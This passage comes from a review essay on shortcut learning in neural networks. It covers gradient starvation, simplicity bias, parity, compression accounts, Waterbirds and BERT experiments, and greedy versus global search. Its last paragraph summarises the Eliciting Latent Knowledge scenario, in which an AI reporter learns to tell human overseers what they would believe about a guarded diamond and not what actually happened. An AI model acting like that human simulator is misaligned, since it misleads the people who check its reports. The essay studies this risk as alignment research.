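Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, use a stronger definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, which gives the problem exactly one best solution. The theorem describes that solution, not how training reaches it. An exhaustive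 search over the same loss would therefore also starve the weaker feature, so greedy steps don't cause the starvation in this theorem.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Shifting the clusters slightly, to leave a narrow gap for a straight line, was enough to make the network use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary then ran very close to the points. Longer training, the usual forms of regularisation, another optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

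Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did bring it back. This penalty stops the network from becoming ever more confident through one feature, so the examples continue to push it towards learning the others. On coloured digits where colour was a misleading shortcut, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. Pezeshki and colleagues explain the aim with the example of a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but it can keep the network from learning chess.

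### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

In the 100 photographs, the two exceptions kept pulling the network towards using cow shape. They might not do so if the network can memorise them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a case in which the network memorises the exceptions even though a perfect feature is available from the start.

In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the correct label itself. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large in scale, that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier could have been perfect using only the correct label, but it relied mainly on the shortcut. It classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 per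 cent of the time, it scored below 40 per cent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

If a linear model can separate the classes, scaling up its weights along any separating direction brings the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, the one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the true label, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same output.

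The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, and the classifier uses the noise inputs to fit them. Each example has its own random pattern across these inputs, so a small weight on each input adds up to a large correction for that example. On other examples, the effects of these weights mostly cancel out. With d noise inputs, the correction grows in proportion to d, while the effect on other examples grows only as √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

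The search matters here because it determines which of the many classifiers that fit the data is learned. The order of learning and poor local minima don't affect the choice, since training reaches the same solution from any starting point. A global search that broke ties by choosing the smallest weights would pick the same classifier, while one that broke ties by choosing the fewest inputs would pick the perfect feature.

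Puli and colleagues propose keeping gradient descent but changing the loss so that it rises again once a margin gets too large, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. A classifier that relies on the shortcut can't easily give equal margins to an example where the shortcut agrees with the label and one where it disagrees. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the perfect feature when there are fewer input dimensions than examples.

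### Features with no slope towards them

Some features produce almost no gradient until a network has nearly learned them. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. If a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, seeing only one switch doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on. In the same way, a parity over ten bits has no correlation with any one of them, or with any nine together. Rawal and DeWeese's formula for the first plateau doesn't apply to parity, because the formula requires some direct correlation between the inputs and the label.

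*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews what theorists have proved about which features networks learn first. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 and 2022 that what a two-layer network can learn efficiently by SGD depends on a "staircase" property. One target with this property is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is +1 or −1. The first term correlates with a single input, so the network can learn it. Once the network responds to x₁, it has a gradient for learning the second term, and then the third. The parity x₁x₂x₃ alone lacks the property because it has no earlier terms to learn first. The staircase property is necessary for this kind of learning and nearly sufficient. Other researchers have proved that training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on a fixed parity fails in a way that gets exponentially worse with the number of bits.

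When a parity determines the label and the data also contain a shortcut, gradient descent can detect the shortcut at once, but learning it creates no slope towards the parity. A local search would miss this perfect feature, while a global search such as enumeration would find it if the problem were small. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten bits out of twenty, and a wrong choice agrees with the label of a random example only half the time, so thirty examples would normally rule out all but the right one.

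It has two limits, however. One is that the classic hardness result applies to every method that learns only from averages over the examples. A gradient is such an average, and so is a candidate's accuracy in an exhaustive search. That search succeeds only by testing an enormous number of candidates, about 9 × 10⁵⁸ if 100 of 200 bits are relevant. Ordinary algebra can still recover the parity quickly if the labels contain no errors, but it doesn't work for tasks such as recognising cows.

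The other limit is that few features outside puzzles behave like parity. Legs, horns and hides are each some evidence that a photograph shows a cow, so a network can learn the concept gradually. Even for parity, the barrier depends on the data and the architecture. Paren cites proofs that networks can learn parities if the inputs are not uniformly random, and that a single attention head can efficiently identify the relevant bits where a comparable ordinary network cannot. Barak and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that standard networks do learn parities over a few bits, after a long period in which the weights make progress but the loss stays nearly flat.

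### Shortcuts as compression

Perhaps the path of training matters less than all this suggests. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict which feature a network will use without following its training at all. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits to describe the model + number of examples × average bits per label given the model

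A simple model has a short description but leaves more of each label unexplained. A shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of each label unexplained. If a perfect feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives the shorter total description of model and labels after roughly 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. On this view, a network with too little data uses the shortcut because it is the best compression of what the network has seen, and with more data the network will switch to the perfect feature.

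More data can also lead a model away from the intended feature. Some features predict the training labels even better than the intended one but hold only in the settings where the data were collected. These features may be complicated, but with enough examples their better fit outweighs the added complexity, and the model learns them. The model then learns the intended feature only when there are enough examples to rule out the simple shortcut but too few to justify the complicated one.

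Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with three clues to the label: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark from a bank of patterns that the network had to memorise. They varied how complex and reliable the clues were, predicted the dataset size at which one clue should replace another, and trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

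This is weaker evidence against the idea that greedy search causes shortcuts than it first appears. The ideal compressor in the theory does compare all the candidates and pick the best, but Marty and colleagues measure how many bits each feature takes by training networks on data in which only that feature is informative. A feature counts as "simple" if the networks learn it from few examples, so the measurement already includes any bias of gradient descent toward certain features. The rule "read the second input" in Puli and colleagues' example is about as short as a rule can be, yet it could still count as complex if gradient descent were slow to learn it. The theory successfully predicts how features compete once the number of bits for each is known, but it doesn't show how much of that number is due to the search.

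The compression account also leaves out training time, which sometimes matters a great deal. Paren trained Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parities. A Transformer twice as wide, with thirty times as many examples and twice as many training steps, did worse than the original. Under the compression account, more data should favour the complex feature, but here it slowed optimisation so much that the model could not fit even its training examples. The effect shrank when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, but it did not disappear. Ordinary fully connected networks given the same task improved steadily with more data, though the two kinds of model also differed in size and training settings.

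### How far the proofs reach

Nearly all the results on plateaus and drops require very small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion note that wide networks with large starting weights provably reach zero training loss, but their weights hardly move and they don't learn new features. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, from a different starting point. Practical networks lie between these extremes. Researchers have seen stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers, but whether the steps appear depends on the scale of the starting weights.

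The theorem on gradient starvation assumes the opposite extreme, a network so wide that its weights barely change. It also uses cross-entropy, while most of the work on plateaus uses squared error, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined into a proof that learning one feature early prevents another from being learned later. Boursier and Flammarion prove a result of this kind from start to finish, but for three data points and a network that visibly fails to fit them.

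The theory is also incomplete for networks that are both deep and nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues also solved the training of linear networks with any number of layers, but only from specially arranged starting weights. For nonlinear networks, the complete descriptions of training mostly cover two layers, and the theorems for deeper networks cover training only up to the first escape. Most of the proofs also replace SGD's noisy steps with infinitely small, noiseless ones. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network closely followed the curves they had derived for linear networks on one task, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

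In the linear theory, a feature is a fixed direction in the input, available from the first step. This idealisation matters particularly for the greed argument, which is about concepts such as "cow" that a network has to build first. The staircase results come closest to describing that process, but they concern sums of products of bits. The theory of small starting weights also does not apply to language models trained further after pretraining, because their weights are by then nowhere near zero.

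## Shortcuts in image and text classifiers

Researchers often plant a shortcut to find out what trained networks rely on. They build a dataset in which two features predict the label and train a classifier on it. Then they scramble one feature at a time and see whether the predictions change. This shows which feature the finished network uses. They would also have to test the network during training to find out which feature it learned first, and they would need training data in which the shortcut sometimes fails to find out whether it persists. In many of the best-known experiments, researchers tested only the finished network.

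### Digits above photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. When they swapped the photographs at random between test images, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they swapped the digits, accuracy fell to chance. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when they were its only clue to the label.

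This experiment shows only that the networks used the shortcut. The digits always indicated the correct label during training, so a network that relied on them got a perfect training score, and no example penalized it for doing so. As with the mazes with red doors, the training data did not distinguish the shortcut from the intended task.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues made the harder features more accurate than the easy one. Each example was a point with many coordinates. One coordinate separated the classes with a single cut but was right only 95 per cent of the time. Each of the others separated them perfectly but required six cuts, because the classes alternated in seven bands along it. Small networks trained without the easy coordinate learned the bands and reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples. Networks trained with it scored about 95 per cent, and their accuracy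 fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that coordinate. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

The networks in this experiment reached between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent training accuracy, more than the easy coordinate allows. They must have fitted most of the exceptions some other way, probably by memorising them, because the extra accuracy did not carry over to new examples. Puli and colleagues' linear classifiers did the same. So the shortcut persisted to the end of training even though the data contained exceptions to it. This is compatible with the compression account, because a dataset large enough for a network to learn the bands on their own may still be too small for them to displace a rule that is right 95 per cent of the time. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because networks that memorise the exceptions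 and networks that use the bands both fit the training data almost perfectly, and nobody enumerated them to see which kind is more common.

Shah and colleagues come closest to proving which features a network learns first. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one single-cut coordinate and one three-band coordinate, both perfectly predictive. They prove that within a fixed number of gradient steps, the network puts nearly all its useful weight on the single-cut coordinate, while the weights on the three-band coordinate barely move from their random starting values. By then the network classifies almost perfectly, and the theorem doesn't cover later training.

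### Predictive features and available features

Shah and colleagues call a feature simple if a classifier can use it with few straight cuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that could make a network prefer a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Availability is hard to define precisely, and Paren lists several measures that other researchers have proposed, including how slowly the feature varies across the input and how well a simple readout can decode it from an untrained network. Hermann and colleagues mainly varied the size of the feature's signal in the input.

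They generated data with an intended feature that predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often. Because both features were imperfect, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the ideal classifier does.

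When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger signal. With a large enough signal, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In the experiments on network depth, for example, the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the signal of the other feature, and deeper networks relied on it more. Networks with linear hidden units had much less bias than networks with the usual nonlinear units, even though both started from the same weights and trained on the same data.

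The paper's theory gives a rule for when this happens. Suppose the average value of a feature is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with random variation around each, and the input contains the feature multiplied by a. A higher μ makes the feature more predictive, and a higher a makes it more available. Under several approximations, a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A feature that predicts the class with 90 per cent accuracy has μ ≈ 1.28, and one with 85 per cent accuracy has μ ≈ 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its a is more than about 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, this difference in sensitivity is exactly zero for any values of a.

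Gradient descent is equally greedy in both kinds of network, but one kind mostly lacks the bias, so greedy steps alone are not enough to cause it. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did rely on an oversized shortcut, but it could use the hundreds of noise inputs in their data to memorise the shortcut's exceptions. Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, without such noise.

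The same preference appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, with a colour that depended on the label, and an image network relied too much on whichever shape was larger. They also used Waterbirds, a standard test set made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is whether the background shows water or land. Even when the bird itself was 99 per cent predictive of the label, networks were far more sensitive to the background than an ideal classifier would be. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. All these measurements come from trained networks, so they show which features a network uses but not when it learned them.

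### Does the intended feature go unlearned?

A network may have learned to recognise birds even if its predictions don't depend on them. A classifier's earlier layers compute features, and its last layer gives each feature a weight for each class. The earlier layers could compute the intended feature while the last layer gives it too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training a network normally, freezing everything except the last layer, and fitting a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird in the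 wrong setting. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Blond men make up about 1 per cent of the pictures.

| Worst-group accuracy (per cent) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other images, then trained on the task | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| The same network with a new last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the task from random weights | 6.9 | 39.8 |
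| The same network with a new last layer | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained only, with a new last layer | 88.7 | 73.1 |

The ordinary network in the first row did badly on the worst group. With a new last layer, the same network matched or nearly matched the best specialised methods of the time, though its average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both datasets. The method also worked on text, with BERT as the network. On MultiNLI, BERT must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It relies too much on words such as "no" and "never" as signs of a contradiction. A new last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent.

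The last three rows of the table show how much of this is due to pretraining. On Waterbirds, a network that had never been trained on the task scored 88.7 per cent with a new last layer, so most of what it needed to recognise birds came from pretraining on a million everyday photographs. The same procedure reached only 53.9 per cent when it started from random weights. CelebA is better evidence that networks learn the intended feature alongside a shortcut, because a network trained from scratch on it reached 85.0 per cent. That network also had far more images to learn from than the few thousand in Waterbirds.

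Kirichenko and colleagues also checked that the new features did not come from the small balanced dataset. When they trained every layer from scratch on that dataset, Waterbirds accuracy was only 35.6 per cent. They found that the background is not always the easier feature. When they reversed the task and had networks classify the background, with the bird as the misleading clue, the networks relied on the bird and scored 77.4 per cent on the worst group, close to the result for the original task.

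These results count against a strong version of gradient starvation, in which a network never learns the intended feature. They are compatible with the version Pezeshki and colleagues proved, which concerns how strongly the network's output responds to a feature. A feature can be present in the earlier layers and still have little effect on the output. The greed argument relies on both versions. Its early steps assume that heuristics slow the learning of better ones, which these experiments make less likely. In its later steps, the network can have the right concept while the old heuristics still control its output, which is roughly the state of the Waterbirds networks before retraining.

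Last-layer retraining also shows that greedy search isn't needed to explain why the original last layer gave too much weight to the background. With the features frozen, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so a local search ends up in the same place as a global one. The new last layer did better because the data had changed. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer on a balanced selection from the original training images, it still reached 90.2 per cent on Waterbirds. The exceptions had been in the training data all along, but too few of them to count for much in an average loss. This reasoning doesn't cover the earlier layers, where greedy search could still affect which features the last layer can use.

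*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that this repair assumes ordinary training learns features well and independently, and that it needs a small dataset that the shortcut does not affect. Collecting one normally requires knowing what the shortcut is. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work that avoids the need for such a dataset by giving extra weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. Retraining the last layer also recovers less in some cases. Standard image networks classify mostly by texture, and when shape and texture conflicted, one such network followed shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Fitting a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent.

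### The photographs again

Networks trained on Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs are a harder test, because the digit always agrees with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised network and varied how often the two agreed. At 95 or 99 per cent agreement, a new last layer could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. So one exception in a hundred was enough for the network to learn the photographs well.

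When the digit and photograph agreed in every training image, the network misclassified every image with a mismatched digit, and fitting a new last layer recovered little. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the digits and then fitted a new last layer to classify the photographs. It was right 61.4 per cent of the time in the worst group, because edge and shape detectors learned from digits help somewhat with any image. The network trained on both halves did about equally well, so there is no sign that it had learned anything from the photographs. When a second, harder digit replaced the photograph, the network trained on both halves reached about 99 per cent, against about 92 per cent for the control, so it had learned about the second digit although it never needed to.

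In a doctoral thesis four years later, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small fully connected network on the digits and photographs in repeated rounds. After each round, Yunis identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, which roughly correspond to the features the network relied on most, and blocked the next round's gradient steps from using them. Swapping the digits made the early networks get nearly every image wrong, while swapping the photographs had no effect. After many rounds, the photographs mattered more, and swapping them produced errors on more than 60 per cent of images.

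Yunis also looked for the photographs inside the networks, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. On the networks' middle layers, the probe told cars from trucks 65.1 per cent of the time for early rounds and 69.3 per cent for late rounds, while guessing would give 50 per cent. This is weak evidence that networks represent the photographs after ordinary training, because only the first round was ordinary training and the probe combined the activity of five networks. Yunis also warns that the figures are probably too high, since the probe was itself nearly as large as a network. The experiment had no control like Kirichenko and colleagues' digits-only network, which scored nearly as well in their experiment.

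Gradient starvation is therefore best supported as an explanation when an easy feature is never wrong and the intended one is much harder. With even a few exceptions, networks can represent both features, which fits the earlier calculation with 98 and 2 photographs. Yunis's method also shows that a local search can learn to use the photographs, since gradient descent did so once the digits were harder to exploit, without comparing distant candidates.

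### When a learned shortcut helps

In the grass example, half of the remaining pull towards cow shape came from the two exceptions. A fully learned shortcut might therefore help a network that has room to learn a better rule. The shortcut would remove the influence of the examples it explains, leaving the exceptions to drive further learning. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report an experiment in which this effect, which they call shortcut saturation, seems to happen.

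Chou and Hoang trained small Transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, and trained 30 networks for each setting, identical except for the random seed. They counted a network as having learned the true rule if, at any checkpoint, it got all 2,048 examples right in a test set where the shortcut always failed.

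| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no better than chance) | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70 per cent | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90 per cent | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

For the larger network, a strong shortcut made success far more likely. Balancing the data, a common remedy for shortcuts, gave the worst results.

This experiment did follow networks throughout training. When the shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time, every network learned it first. Within the first 100 passes through the data, the networks were almost perfect on examples that fitted the shortcut, but their accuracy on exceptions was close to zero. The smallest networks stayed that way for all 15,000 passes. Most of the larger ones later began to get the exceptions right, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000, while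 keeping nearly all their accuracy on the other examples. Early in training, the networks attended mostly to the largest number, but those that learned the true rule later gave that number much less attention. Whether a network kept using the shortcut depended on its architecture and random seed.

Chou and Hoang attribute this to the strength of the gradients. When the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time, a network that uses only the shortcut grows more confident until each exception's gradient is about nine times as large as an ordinary example's. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the smallest networks and averaged 16.8 in the larger ones. With 100 examples and a ready-made correct feature, the gradients' total pull towards the true rule would still fall from 50 at the start to 18, as in the theory of gradient starvation, but the exceptions' share of it would rise to half. The smallest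 networks also had strong gradients from the exceptions but stayed stuck, so the ratio can't be the whole explanation.

The failures with balanced data may have another cause. Whether a sum is odd is a parity function, so with balanced data a network starts with almost no gradient to follow. Making the shortcut predictive gives the network something to learn and, at the same time, changes which sequences appear in the training data. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational.

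Imbalance affected the results in all four versions of the task. In a version with three possible answers, the shortcut is right a third of the time by chance. At that level, none of the 30 larger networks succeeded. They succeeded 90 per cent of the time when the shortcut was right in half of the examples, and 93 per cent when it was right in only 15 per cent. The advantage of larger networks was less consistent. In a different three-answer version, the best one-layer networks succeeded in half of the runs, more often than any two-layer network.

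Networks that learned the true rule did not always keep it, either. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached a perfect score on the exceptions, but 15 of those later returned almost entirely to the shortcut. A network can therefore leave a proxy and come back to it while its data and training objective stay the same.

### Hospitals, shading and camera effects

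Researchers don't add the shortcuts in real-world data themselves, so they have to find them. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a case they call especially alarming, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on the metal markers that particular hospitals leave in their chest X-rays.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34 per cent were. The network's score, the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital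 alone would have scored 0.861, and a network trained to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Zech and colleagues also resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. The network then did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the training hospitals. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. Because the researchers varied the prevalence themselves, the experiment identifies the difference in prevalence as a cause of the gap in scores.

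A global search would not have avoided the hospital shortcut. Patients at Mount Sinai were far more likely to have pneumonia, so the hospital is informative in the pooled data. The classifier with the lowest possible loss on that data therefore uses both the lungs and the hospital.

Recent work suggests that shortcuts can do harm even without a change of hospital. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the useful information is in fine patterns spread across the image, such as classifying tissue under a microscope, fabrics or types of ground. They split each image into components, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Networks based most of their decisions on a few of the most gradual components, which they attribute to background effects such as shading and the camera.

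They then removed these components from the training and test images and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy on images like those in training rose by up to 10 per cent, and accuracy on foggy images by up to 40 per cent. Results were similar with other architectures, optimisers and training settings. The fine detail was therefore a better basis for classification, and gradient descent could learn it once the easier clue was gone. On CIFAR10, which contains photographs of everyday objects, the same treatment improved accuracy by only 0.6 per cent, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of image. Because the experiment changed the data but not the search method, it doesn't show whether a different search would have used the fine detail while the easier clue was still present.

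A preference for slow, smooth features can be useful. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the strength of this preference in CLIP, a family of large models trained to match images with captions. They did this by smoothing the network's hidden units or rescaling some of its layers. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger preference for simple features tended to do better on new kinds of images, while models with a weaker one were better at resisting images that an attacker had subtly altered. They attribute simplicity bias mainly to the architecture, and say that gradient descent can reinforce it.

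### A hundred copies of one text classifier

Hubinger cited repeated BERT runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) as evidence of path dependence. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, all starting from the same pretrained network. The copies differed only in the last layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, with accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

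McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs that contain the same words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of agreement will predict that it does. The copies' accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Some copies relied on the shortcut every time, while others had at least partly learned to use word order.

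Every copy had the same data, architecture and loss, so the differences in how far the models relied on the shortcut came from small accidents of training. More recently, and on a much smaller scale, 23 of Chou and Hoang's 30 nearly identical runs learned the true rule and 7 did not. Yunis looked for such differences in small language models trained on simple stories and tested on articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of six independently trained models gave better results on the articles than a single model three times as wide, but slightly worse results on the stories. Each run may have learned something the others missed, but averaging also cancels random errors, so it would help even if all six had learned the same features.

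Variation between runs shows that the result depends on chance as well as on the data. It doesn't show that greedy search causes shortcuts, because a global search that broke ties at random would also return a different classifier each time. If most of the networks that fit MultiNLI treat shared words as a sign of agreement, a random draw would usually return one of them, and gradient descent is doing nothing unusual. If such networks are rare, gradient descent must favor them. The accuracies of 100 trained copies can't distinguish these cases, because the same kind of search produced all 100.

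## What a global search would find instead

Nobody can enumerate all the networks that fit MultiNLI, but on a small enough problem we can do a global search by hand and compare it with a greedy one.

### Three bits, one of them a shortcut

Suppose each input consists of three bits, b₁, b₂ and s, each either +1 or −1. The bits b₁ and b₂ are fair coin flips, and the correct label is their product, so it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The bit s is a shortcut. There are eight possible inputs, and a rule assigns +1 or −1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

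First, suppose s matches the label in 95 per cent of the training examples. The correlation between two bits like these is the share of examples in which they agree minus the share in which they differ, so the label has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with s. Its correlation with b₁ or b₂ alone is 0, as with the lamp and its two switches.

A simple greedy learner adds one bit at a time to its rule, and only if that bit immediately reduces its errors. It starts with s and is right 95 per cent of the time. Adding b₁ or b₂ alone doesn't help, because the best guess is still s whatever the value of the added bit. The learner therefore stops at 95 per cent, although b₁ and b₂ together would give it a perfect rule. Enumerating all 256 rules does find the product of b₁ and b₂, which is the only rule with no errors if all eight inputs occur in training.

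Enumeration still needs enough data. Each of the four inputs on which s is wrong makes up 1.25 per cent of the examples. A random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain all four, but a sample of 100 will lack at least one of them about three times out of four. Every missing input doubles the number of rules that fit perfectly.

The greedy learner's failure also depends on which changes it can make. A learner that keeps a table of eight answers and corrects one at a time is just as local and greedy, but every correction lowers the error, so it reaches the product in at most eight steps. Real networks don't necessarily get stuck on such problems either, since Barak and colleagues found that standard networks learn parities over a few bits. The example illustrates the kind of mistake that a global search removes, but not how often gradient descent makes it.

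Now suppose s matches the label in every training example. Only four of the eight inputs then occur, and a rule can fit them perfectly whatever it outputs on the other four, so enumeration finds 2⁴ = 16 rules tied for best. One is the product, and another is the shortcut, "answer s". Breaking the tie in favour of the shortest rule selects the shortcut, because it depends on only one bit. The product depends on two, and the other 14 rules depend on all three. The shortcut is wrong on all four inputs missing from training.

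A global search removes errors caused by the order in which a learner picks things up, but it can't add information that the data lack. When several rules fit equally well, the outcome depends on the prior, the learner's preference among rules before it saw any examples. Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions, resembles the problem of learning order. Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs always agreed, which more closely resembles the case where several rules fit equally well.

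### Three ideals of global search

"The best solution" can mean the one with the lowest training loss, a random draw from all the solutions that fit, or the shortest program that fits. These three meanings agree in the first version of the three-bit problem, if all eight inputs occur, but not in the second.

| | s right 95 per cent of the time | s always right |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner, one bit at a time | Shortcut | Shortcut |
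| Lowest loss | Product | 16-way tie |
| Random draw among perfect rules | Product | Product in one draw out of 16 |
| Shortest perfect rule | Product | Shortcut |

With realistic data, minimising the training loss also rewards fitting the accidents of a particular sample. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small networks that already predicted the next symbol perfectly in artificial languages, such as one made up of correctly matched brackets. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones. When it minimised only the training loss, with a cap on network size, it moved away from the perfect networks. In a toy version of English, the training loss fell to 4 per cent below the true grammar's, while the test loss rose to 39 per cent above the true grammar's.

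Although a genetic algorithm is not a global search, it found networks with a lower training loss than the perfect one, so a global search for the lowest loss would have rejected the perfect network too. When Abudy and colleagues added the length of the network's description to the loss, the test loss stayed within about 2 per cent of the optimum in all six languages. This objective has no gradient, so they could not use it with gradient descent. With the plain loss or the usual penalties on large weights, gradient descent also drifted away from the perfect networks.

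The result of a random draw depends on what one draws from. Drawing from the 16 perfect rules gives each the same chance. Drawing random weights until a network fits favors rules that many weight settings produce, and excludes rules that the architecture can't express. For example, a single neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold, can compute only five of the 16 rules. These include the shortcut but not the product, so a random draw of single neurons would never find the intended rule.

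Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, compare a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data with the smallest network that fits. They study deep networks whose weights are all 0 or 1, trained on data with some wrong labels, and prove that fitting the wrong labels does only moderate harm in both cases. If noise flips 10 per cent of the training labels at random, both networks are wrong on about 10 per cent of new inputs, given enough data. Harel and colleagues cite a similar theorem by Manoj and Srebro for the shortest program that fits. These theorems concern new inputs of the same kind as the training data, where a shortcut works as well as it did in training, so they can't show which choice would avoid proxies.

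Which program is shortest depends on the language it is written in. If "the first two bits agree" were a single built-in word, the product would be as short as the shortcut. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has a similar effect. A network that has already learned a lot of structure from varied data needs fewer extra bits to describe a robust feature, so it can switch to that feature with less data.

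### When a better search does worse

In the three-bit problem, the intended rule gets a perfect training score. This is no longer true if the score comes from people who can be fooled.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the cameras will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the video and provide the reporter's training answers. The designers want a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. But a reporter could also do well by working out what a person watching the video would believe and answering with that. The paper calls this reporter the human simulator.

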